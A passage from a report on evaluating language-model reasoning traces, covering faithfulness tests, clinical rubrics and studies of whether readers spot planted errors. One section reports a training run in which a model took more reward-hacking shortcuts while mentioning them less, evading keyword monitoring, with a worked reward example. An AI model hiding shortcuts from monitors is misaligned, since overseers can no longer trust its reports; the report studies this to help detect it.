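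Researchers can keep the computation manageable by having annotators read the trace and choose which steps to test. Restarting a model 50 times at each step of a 300-step trace takes 15,000 completions. If annotators first name the five steps they think decided the answer, running the model 400 times from before and after each one takes 4,000 completions, and 400 runs per point are enough to detect differences of about 10 percentage points. The results also show how often the annotators were right, but this method will miss decisive steps that no annotator named.

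### Rewarding reasoning for how it reads

When developers train a model using judgements of its written reasoning, the model may learn to change what it writes without changing its behaviour. Google analysed a training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, and found that the model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. In these shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

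Over the course of training, Gemini 4 Argon used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

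The fall of 61% overstates the drop in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently and 89 openly. If the total rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones quadrupled. The model probably also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a shortcut. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for those words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the problem got worse.

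An invented example shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. A pass earns 1 point, and a grader that reads the reasoning deducts 0.7 points if it finds a plan to take the shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
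| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes openly taking a shortcut less rewarding than doing the task honestly, as the developer intended. But taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the highest reward, so whenever the model happens to leave the plan out of its reasoning, training makes that omission more likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

The Google run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other runs. There is some evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

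Human ratings can create the same incentive if developers use them as rewards. Raters who score traces for coherence will mark down a passage that raises a doubt about the method and never resolves it. The model can raise its score by resolving the doubt or by leaving it out, and leaving it out is easier. Rewarding annotators' judgments of faithfulness, made from the text, would be riskier still. A model could learn to discuss rejected options and hide contradictions regardless of what produced its answer, and the ratings would rise even if the traces became less faithful.

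Developers who want readable text can avoid much of this by rewarding a separate summary or explanation instead of the trace. If they do reward the trace, they need evidence from outside it, such as counts of shortcuts in the solutions, and a comparison run without the reward. Researchers who compare traces from several models should also find out, where they can, whether any developer trained the reasoning to please readers. If only one did, that model's traces may get the highest ratings and be the least informative about how it reached its answers.

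## Judging whether reasoning follows human practice

To judge whether a trace resembles what a competent person would write, raters need something to compare it with. They can use their own way of solving the problem, a reference solution, or their profession's written standard. The same trace may do well against one and badly against another.

### One trace, three verdicts

In one problem that Wan and colleagues used, Elvis drives west from his house for 5 hours and then east for 8, always at 18 miles per hour. The question is how far from the house he ends up. Suppose a model writes, "He drives east for 3 hours longer than west, and 3 × 18 = 54 miles."

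| Standard | Invented example | Verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own method | Subtract the hours, then multiply | Exactly what I would do |
| A reference solution | 5 × 18 = 90, 8 × 18 = 144, 144 − 90 = 54 | Right answer, but both distances are missing |
| A written standard | A school mark scheme with one mark for each distance and one for the answer | 1 mark out of 3 |

The reference in the table follows reasoning that scored 5 out of 5 in the original study. Subtracting the hours is just as correct, but a rater who sees the reference alongside the trace will look for 90 and 144. Using a reference makes raters more consistent, but it also leads them to penalize other sound methods. A researcher can reduce this penalty by supplying several references. If raters use their own methods instead, the ratings depend on who the raters are. A written standard lists what people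 should write down, which may be more than they usually write.

### Rewriting what a person would not have written

In the 2024 study, ten raters aged 23 to 30 scored reasoning traces. They were an assistant professor, six PhD candidates and three master's students, all with technical degrees. They also read a randomly chosen trace and considered whether its logic flowed as a human solver's would. If it didn't, they rewrote it but kept the correct answer.

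The resulting solutions served as references for three automatic measures of text quality. On 200 questions, the traces that Wan and colleagues' method chose scored higher than randomly chosen ones about 61%, 55% and 58% of the time on the three measures. This advantage is small, and it could also come from wording shared with the references.

Unlike a score of 3 out of 5, a rewrite shows what the rater would change. But people who edit a text tend to keep its method. A rater who would have subtracted Elvis's hours might only tidy up a trace that works out both distances, so the "human" reference would still follow the model's approach. Researchers can avoid this by having raters solve the problem before they see the trace. The rewriting was manageable because responses had a limit of 1,024 tokens, but few raters would want to rewrite a trace of 20,000.

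### Formal or everyday reasoning

People also reason differently depending on the setting. The October 2026 comparison by Ozeki and colleagues used 200 short inferences in ten patterns. In six of them, classical logic and everyday judgement disagree. For example, in classical logic, "The Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece", because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. Most people would reject this inference.

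On inferences like this one, which are formally valid but sound wrong, a Qwen3 model trained to reason gave the everyday answer only 2.5% of the time. A Qwen3 model without that training, told to work step by step, gave it 66.7% of the time.

Two annotators labelled the style of 68 traces from these models and disagreed mostly over the labels "formal" and "mixed". Four examples from the paper show how they decided.

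| Inference | Model | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower and Socrates | Reasoning | Formal | Formal |
| A power cut could be due to a storm or a fallen tree, so it could be due to a storm | Non-reasoning | Formal | Mixed |
| You ought to recycle a bottle, so you ought to recycle it or burn it at home | Non-reasoning | Everyday | Mixed |
| A birdwatcher may leave binoculars unused, so the birdwatcher may use them | Non-reasoning | Mixed | Mixed |

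In the bottle trace, the model mentions the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but rejects the conclusion partly because burning plastic is harmful. The trace is "mixed" if the label describes everything in the text, but "everyday" if the label describes only the reasoning that decides the answer. Instructions to annotators should specify which one the label describes.

The "everyday" answers came from research in logic, philosophy and linguistics, not from a survey, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgements of individual items might differ. The models' answers also depended partly on the instructions. When the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, the Qwen3 reasoning model's share of everyday answers in the six disputed patterns rose from 28% to 76%. It therefore helps to check whether the prompt specified which kind of reasoning to use before marking a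 trace down as too formal.

### Scoring against a profession's standard

Medical schools have to grade reasoning, so researchers can borrow their scales. R-IDEA is a ten-point scale for the reasoning in doctors' notes. It gives up to 4 points for summarizing the case, and up to 2 each for listing possible diagnoses, explaining the reasoning and considering alternatives. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of such scales, reports moderate agreement on the original IDEA scale, with intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64, and a correlation of 0.84 on R-IDEA, the revised version. The review notes that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written the reasoning down, not what produced the answer.

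*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 teaching cases, each divided into four stages from the patient's arrival to the test results. Two senior physicians scored the 80 responses and agreed on 79 of them, with a kappa of 0.89.

| Writer | Perfect R-IDEA scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
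| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Senior physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Physicians in training | 16 of 72 | 22% |

These results don't show that o1-preview reasons like a physician. Most of the physicians' responses fell short of full marks, so a model that wrote as physicians usually do would have scored lower. The prompt also helped because, according to the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), it asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which is close to what the scale rewards. With 78 perfect scores, the scale has almost no room to show that a later model is better.

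On the same cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than the physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, although that comparison used only 18 cases.

A trace can also score well on R-IDEA when the model has failed to gather the facts it needs. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues had 32 models work through 20 blood-cancer cases in three rounds, requesting information one item at a time. On an adapted R-IDEA scale, traces from 17 of the models averaged 8.22, and 91% scored at least 6, a threshold earlier researchers proposed for high-quality reasoning. Yet the best model's overall accuracy was only 68%. In the last round, the models obtained about a quarter of the available information and often left genetic results unexamined. A trace can lose few points for such omissions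 if it clearly explains the results it has.

The results section gives a correlation of 0.56 between the scores and accuracy across models, although the abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated from accuracy". More accurate models tended to write better-scoring traces, even though most traces scored well. Because the study was so large, Braitsch and colleagues used a language model instead of physicians to score the traces, and checked its accuracy against one experienced blood specialist.

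Some medical rubrics reward answers that few doctors would give. In another part of the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview's median score for managing patients' care was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. A physician who blogs as allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that one question offered points for 22 items and had no penalty for unnecessary tests. In a separate test of diagnostic planning, o1-preview scored 1 out of 2 after proposing more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease.

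A rubric can discourage this by deducting points for tests that a competent doctor wouldn't order. It can also give important items more weight. Jiang and colleagues describe 184 weighted criteria on which models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32–42% of those essential to safety. Scores from different rubrics aren't interchangeable, however, and *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the protocol for a forthcoming study, notes that recent studies have each used their own rubric.

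### Asking experts how they would have done it

In *Intelligence without intuition* (2026), Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner had five Austrian physiotherapists, all lecturers who also treated patients, read what three reasoning models wrote about five cases of low-back pain. The physiotherapists scored the texts out of 10 and answered the question "How do the generated reasoning steps differ from your own?"

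The median scores for reasoning were 8 or 9, in the scale's competent and proficient ranges, but the physiotherapists' comments were less favourable. They described checklists of tests with little to connect them, early commitment to one diagnosis, and none of the "gut feeling" they would use to decide what to examine first. Some of the traces were unavailable, so the models were prompted to summarize their reasoning step by step, which may partly explain the checklists.

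Committing too early is a fault in anyone's reasoning, but a disjointed list of tests may still lead to the right treatment. A follow-up question could separate these two kinds of difference: "Would this difference change what you did for the patient?"

The physiotherapists' scores for reasoning had an intraclass correlation of 0.00, even though this question had the most detailed instructions. A fifth of these scores were missing in every task, so one of the five physiotherapists probably skipped the question. The scores were generally high, and this lack of variation may have lowered the correlation. Knauer and colleagues also suggest that physiotherapists disagree about how to manage low-back pain, which would mean there is no single human practice for a model to follow.

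Kidney specialists did only somewhat better. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), by Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues, four specialists gave 0, 1 or 2 points to each of nine reasoning steps in nine cases, without knowing which of four models had written each text. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and planning treatment. The models' overall averages, from 6.23 to 7.57, look like sums of the four specialists' scores, with a maximum of 8. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is reported to have averaged 8.00 on one step with a standard deviation of 0.87. If 8 is the maximum, that is impossible, because every score would have to be 8 and the standard deviation would be 0.

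Both studies give agreement for the average of all the raters, which is more stable than one person's rating. If k raters have an average-rating correlation of A, the figure for a single rater is:

single = A / [k − (k − 1)A]

*Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of two reasoning models, is also in the table. It reports both kinds of figure, which together imply seven raters.

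| Field and criterion | Raters | Average of all raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy, all criteria | 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Kidney medicine, quality of each step | 4 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Radiology, comprehensibility | 7 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Radiology, factual accuracy | 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

In radiology, raters agreed much more about facts than about how easy the text was to understand. A study of whether reasoning follows human practice probably needs more raters than a study of accuracy, and it should say which kind of judgment its agreement figure covers.

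When experts have good reasons to disagree, a panel's answers can serve as the standard. In the Script Concordance Test, which Jiang and colleagues also review, a doctor or model rates how much a new finding raises or lowers the likelihood of a diagnosis, and scorers compare that rating with a panel's. On 750 items, models chose the two extreme ratings too often and the neutral one too rarely. This difference from human practice is more specific than a lack of gut feeling, and developers can measure whether it shrinks.

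### When likeness matters

Familiar steps are easier to check, because a reader who knows what should come next can notice when it is wrong or missing. Someone who would have worked out both of Elvis's distances will probably notice the error in "8 × 18 = 134". Familiar steps are also easier to teach. A pupil who hasn't learned algebra gets little from a solution that begins by defining x, however elegant it is.

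But reasoning that follows human practice can also repeat common human mistakes. Suppose a car travels 120 miles at 60 miles per hour and returns at 40. Many people would give the average speed as 50, and a trace that did the same would seem natural. The 240-mile round trip takes 2 + 3 = 5 hours, so the average is 48. A rater who would have made the same mistake may give the trace full marks, and familiar wording may make other raters less careful.

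Reasoning can also be correct without resembling anything a person would write. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that they certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

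If a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about 197 days to read at one line a second without a break, raters would give it a very low score for likeness to human practice. But its correctness wouldn't depend on anyone finding it readable. People would only need to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the hypothesis.

Part of the length comes from the formal language. Formal proofs tend to be longer than human ones, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, calls the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor. Formal proofs of the same theorem can also differ greatly in length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version less than a two-hundredth as long.

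Mathematicians still have reasons to want a readable proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that researchers can reuse the intermediate results that others have added to Lean's library. Someone who wants to use an idea from the Riemann proof in another field has to find and understand it first. For that purpose, it makes sense to rate how closely a proof follows human practice, even though this has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

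Physiotherapy has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so researchers who study reasoning about back pain have to rely on experts to judge both whether the reasoning is correct and whether it resembles human practice. They can still separate the two judgments. Raters would solve the case first, then read the trace and mark each departure from their own approach as a mistake, a sound alternative or only a difference in wording.

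## Checking ratings against readers' ability to find errors

Someone who gives a trace 5 out of 5 for coherence may have missed a mistake in it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues gave a general warning about this in the title of their 2020 paper, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Lim and colleagues cite it for the point that people do not necessarily make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Researchers can check whether raters miss mistakes by giving them some reasoning with known errors.

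### Adding an error-finding task

The complete pens trace starts by dividing 12 pens into 4 groups of 3. To plant an error, a researcher could change this to "12 pens are 6 groups of 3" and carry the mistake through to a final answer of 12 pounds. Readers would then see either the original or the altered version and answer three questions.

| Question | What it measures | Right response to the altered trace |
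|---|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | Acceptance | No |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | Detection | Yes |
| Which is the first step that is wrong? | Location | The number of groups |

The word "first" is included because the last step, 6 × 2 = 12, also gives a wrong total, even though the multiplication is correct.

If the researcher alters the first step but leaves the answer at 8 pounds, readers may notice that the numbers clash without checking the groups. The error is then easier to find, but the test is now whether people accept bad reasoning when the answer is right. A study of oversight probably needs both versions.

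Unaltered traces are as important as traces with planted errors. A reader who calls every trace wrong will detect every planted error, and only false alarms on the unaltered traces will show that the reader isn't discriminating. Asking readers to locate the error helps expose guessing, since a reader who is guessing will often pick the wrong step. "I can't tell" should be a separate response, because a reader who is unsure has neither accepted the reasoning nor found a fault in it.

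Researchers who plant errors know where they are and can put the same error into several formats. But one altered number in an otherwise correct solution may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, which can affect the whole approach. Using a model's own wrong answers avoids this problem, but someone then has to work out where each one went wrong. Lim and colleagues planted errors, while Palod and colleagues used a model's own wrong answers and asked only whether readers accepted them.

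### Planted errors in six formats

In a study published in September 2026, Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve school arithmetic problems, logic and date puzzles, and questions that require combining facts from several texts. They kept the 27 of 140 problems that the model got right in all six formats, nine of each kind. They then planted one error in each of 42 traces from nine of the problems. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the question or an earlier step.

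The participants were students recruited through class announcements. The analysis includes 50 of the 64 who started. Each student worked on three problems of one kind and saw each problem in all six formats, in random order. For one problem they answered questions about the structure of the reasoning, for another they looked for errors in it, and for the third they rated how much they would rely on it and how easy it was to understand.

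A false alarm in this table is a correct trace that a reader flagged. The last column gives the share of readers who picked the right step, out of those who picked any step in an altered trace.

| Format | How the model presents its reasoning | False alarms | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answers without a prompt to reason | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step | Works through the problem in order | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
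| Majority vote | Solves the problem five times and takes the most common answer | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan, then carries it out | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Least-to-Most | Splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | Applies a general template for that type of problem | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

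Readers flagged 163 of the 173 altered traces they saw, or 94%, and at least 91% in every format. With so few misses, detection rates can't show which format is best. The traces were short, which would have helped. Readers also saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some versions, so they could compare a flawed solution with a sound one, whereas someone using a chatbot usually has only one solution to read.

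The formats differed much more in how often readers located the error. Readers did so in 21 of 22 responses for plain traces and 12 of 21 for Plan-and-Solve. If the two formats were equally easy to search, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000, treating each response as independent. These figures leave out readers who chose "I cannot determine", but the gap remains when they are included, at 21 of 24 against 12 of 24. Plan-and-Solve may be harder to search because a mistake in the plan can recur when the model carries it out, which gives readers two plausible places to point to, but Lim and colleagues did not test this.

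The false-alarm rates, 2 of 26 (7.7%) and 5 of 26 (19.2%), differ by three responses. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. A study would need about 140 judgements of correct traces in each format to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these readers may only have been unsure.

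The formats also differed in which kinds of problem contained errors. For the questions about facts, the researchers planted errors only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts versions, where they could make a clean edit. Only the scores for those two formats therefore include errors in questions about facts.

Readers correctly located 109 errors but identified the type of only 43. For Plan-and-Solve, they located 12 and identified the type of none. The categories may partly explain this, since a false premise often produces a wrong number, which a reader could reasonably call an incorrect calculation. Asking readers to correct the step would better test whether they understood the error. In the pens problem, they would have to write that 12 pens make 4 groups.

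Readers also disagreed about which steps mattered. Krippendorff's alpha for the key step ranged from 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts to 0.37 for the majority vote, and for the step that introduced an important supporting fact it ranged from 0.05 to 0.48. The wording of the key-step question may have added to the disagreement, because readers could choose the step that led most directly to the final answer or the one that mattered most for producing it. In the pens trace, 4 × 2 = 8 leads most directly to the answer, but a reader could reasonably think that dividing the pens into groups matters more.

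### Did readers prefer the wrong format?

The overall vote is weak evidence for Lim and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer formats that don't help them find errors. When asked which format was most helpful for evaluating a model's output, 13 of the 50 participants (26%) chose Plan-and-Solve and 11 (22%) chose plain step-by-step traces, so the two would have tied if one person had switched from the first to the second.

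On five-point scales, readers rated plain traces highest for both willingness to rely on them (4.04) and ease of understanding (4.12). Plan-and-Solve scored 3.88 and 3.62. A company that chose a format by its average ratings would have picked plain traces, the format in which readers were best at locating errors.

Least-to-Most is the better evidence of a mismatch, because participants voted on how well it helped them check the reasoning. Sixteen chose it as the best format for evaluating a solution critically, compared with six for plain traces. Thirteen thought it made errors easiest to locate, compared with ten for plain traces. Yet it had the highest false-alarm rate. Splitting a problem into parts may have made readers feel more critical without helping them tell sound steps from faulty ones.

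That evidence is limited too. The false alarms were only 5 of 24, and the readers who thought Least-to-Most was good for locating errors were nearly right, since its 90.5% was second only to plain traces. Plain traces won the vote on which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 to 9, so Lim and colleagues overstate the result when they say participants rated Least-to-Most best for detection as well as location. There was also a mismatch in the opposite direction, because Least-to-Most got the second-lowest score for ease of understanding (3.28) but was one of the two best formats for locating errors. A developer who relied on that rating would have rejected it.

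Lim and colleagues also warn of high trust combined with low willingness to verify. On their scale from 1, "I would definitely verify it", to 5, "I would not verify it", the six formats averaged between 1.84 and 2.64, with most nearer to "probably verify" than to "not sure". Participants leaned towards checking every format, though nobody measured whether they actually would.

### Judging answers that readers can't check

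In May 2026, Palod and colleagues published an experiment on readers who can follow an explanation but probably can't solve the problem themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random.

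The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so accepting every answer would have earned them only half the possible bonus.

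The main measure was false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a reader accepts as correct:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

People who read traces accepted 129 of 200 answers, and 54 of those 129 were wrong, a false trust rate of 41.9%.

False trust depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on the readers. Suppose the same people judged 100 answers, 90 of them right. At the rates in this experiment, they would accept 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, or 67.5 right and 5.4 wrong on average. False trust would be 5.4 / 72.9, or about 7%, even though the readers were no better at spotting mistakes. Researchers can therefore compare false trust between studies only if the share of wrong answers is similar, and they should always report both acceptance rates.

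### Better judgement or more willingness to accept

An explanation can raise the share of right answers that people accept by helping them recognize right answers, or by making them more willing to accept anything. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), separates the two:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 10% of everything or 90%. For people who read traces:

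d′ = z(0.750) − z(0.540) = 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57

The average of the same two z values measures willingness to accept. It is 0 for someone with no bias and positive for someone inclined to accept. Palod and colleagues don't report either measure, but both can be calculated from their acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | Willingness to accept |
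|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

(The percentages for answers alone and for two-sided explanations fit 24 people rather than 25.)

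In the table, people who read traces accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Their d′ was slightly higher than that of people who read two-sided explanations. These results fit poorly with Palod and colleagues' description of traces and post-hoc explanations as "persuasive but not informative", which the paper based on people accepting more answers whether or not the answers were correct. The description fits post-hoc explanations a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

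Two-sided explanations led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. Summaries did too, by smaller margins, although the researchers recommend two-sided explanations as the only format that did. False trust was lower in all four groups that saw some reasoning than in the group that saw none. The two-sided format's one advantage is that people judged about as well as they did with traces but were less inclined to accept answers in general, which could matter where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

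The samples are too small to establish that traces help. The difference in d′ between traces and answers alone is about 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. That interval is too narrow, because it treats each person's eight judgements as independent. Traces could change acceptance of wrong answers by anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14, so they may be quite persuasive. People in the two best groups were right about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

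The published samples suggest why the texts didn't help more. In one sample, R1 correctly evaluates an integral. The summary replaces the main calculation with the words "After performing the necessary calculations", which leaves the reader nothing to check. Because the answer is correct, the case against it in the two-sided explanation only lists mistakes that someone might have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. Text like that could make people more cautious about every answer, including the right ones.

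Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly with the answer alone, which supports the decision to recruit people who mostly couldn't solve the problems. Among those who said they couldn't, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 58.9% with traces. Traces also had the lowest false trust in this group, although differences this small could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues nevertheless recommend two-sided explanations for lay users.

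### What readers called helpful

After judging each answer, participants in the four groups that saw some reasoning said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of post-hoc explanations, 72.4% of two-sided explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. Traces had also come last in the earlier ratings of R1's reasoning.

These answers show how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations given only the question and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it. Readers still found these explanations the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, and R1's own trace the least helpful.

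The paper's percentages let us calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers, both when they had called the text helpful and when they had not.

| Text | Helpful: right accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: right accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
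| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful. Perhaps some traces that led to wrong answers were visibly muddled, which gave readers a reason to reject the answer. With two-sided explanations, people judged well only when they found the text helpful. The average helpfulness score doesn't show these patterns. A developer who edited the traces until everyone called them helpful might remove the signs of error that readers were using.

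The table can't show that finding a trace helpful caused people to accept the answer. People gave their verdict before rating helpfulness, so accepting the answer may have led them to call the reasoning helpful. If they rated helpfulness first, the rating could influence the verdict instead. Researchers could use each order for half the participants and see whether the pattern changes.

### When readers have their own view of the answer

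People often have an opinion about the answer before they read the reasoning, especially on moral questions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one everyday scenario each, with a picture, a chain of reasoning by GPT-4, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half the verdicts matched the majority view in an existing dataset and half did not. The researchers separately varied whether the reasoning was clean or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

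Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Reasoning | Majority verdict: flagged an error | Majority verdict: trust | Opposite verdict: flagged an error | Opposite verdict: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
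| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People's trust was related far more strongly to the verdict than to the reasoning. They trusted self-contradictory reasoning that ended in the majority verdict (3.10) more than clean reasoning that ended in the opposite verdict (1.97). Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement with the verdict and at −0.45 with reporting an error.

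It is partly sensible for people to trust a system less when they disagree with its verdict. Anyone who believes that it has just got a moral question wrong has a good reason not to let it decide similar cases alone, however neat its argument. But this tendency makes trust a poor measure of reasoning quality. If one model reaches more popular verdicts than another, people will probably report more trust in it even if its arguments are worse.

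At first sight, disagreeing with the verdict also made people better at finding errors, since they flagged 82% of contradictions instead of 55%. But they flagged far more of the clean reasoning too. The formula for d′ works here if the share of flawed reasoning that people flagged takes the place of right answers accepted, and the share of clean reasoning takes the place of wrong ones. For contradictions it gives about 1.9 with the majority verdict and 1.5 with the opposite one. Readers who disliked the verdict were more willing to report an error, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from clean. (Some of the 27% may not be false alarms. If an argument leads to a verdict that a reader thinks is wrong, the reader can fairly suspect that one of its steps is wrong as well.)

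People had the most trouble noticing missing steps, whichever verdict they saw. They were asked a general question about factual or logical errors, and a more specific one might have helped. Park and colleagues also gave the task to several models. The models found 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, with no more false alarms. With a prompt that concentrated on missing steps, they found 90% but flagged half of the clean reasoning. The researchers did not try the more specific questions on people.

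The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" without changing its content. People reported an error in 47.0% of the flawed reasoning when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Average trust was 2.70 in both cases, so measuring only trust would have missed this difference.

### Explanations for false answers

Ratings of how well an answer is justified, like ratings of trust, can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses came with an explanation but no links to sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers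 and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Explanations also made people agree with Theta more often. Without sources, agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. Even without explanations, people agreed more with the wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The rise was larger for right answers, as it was for traces in the exam study, but the researchers did not report the difference between the two rises as significant.

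Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contained a contradiction. The rating for justification fell only from 5.59 to 5.13.

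Nineteen readers mentioned contradictions in their comments, but most readers still accepted an answer that the text disproved. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Planting a contradiction in some copies of every explanation, as Park and colleagues did, would be a firmer test.

Links to sources worked better than explanations. Where there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful, but the result is still a reason to record what readers do as well as what they conclude. Error-finding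 studies also have to specify whether readers may look things up, because a format that seems dangerous when tested on its own may do less harm to people who check.

### Flawed reasoning beside a right answer

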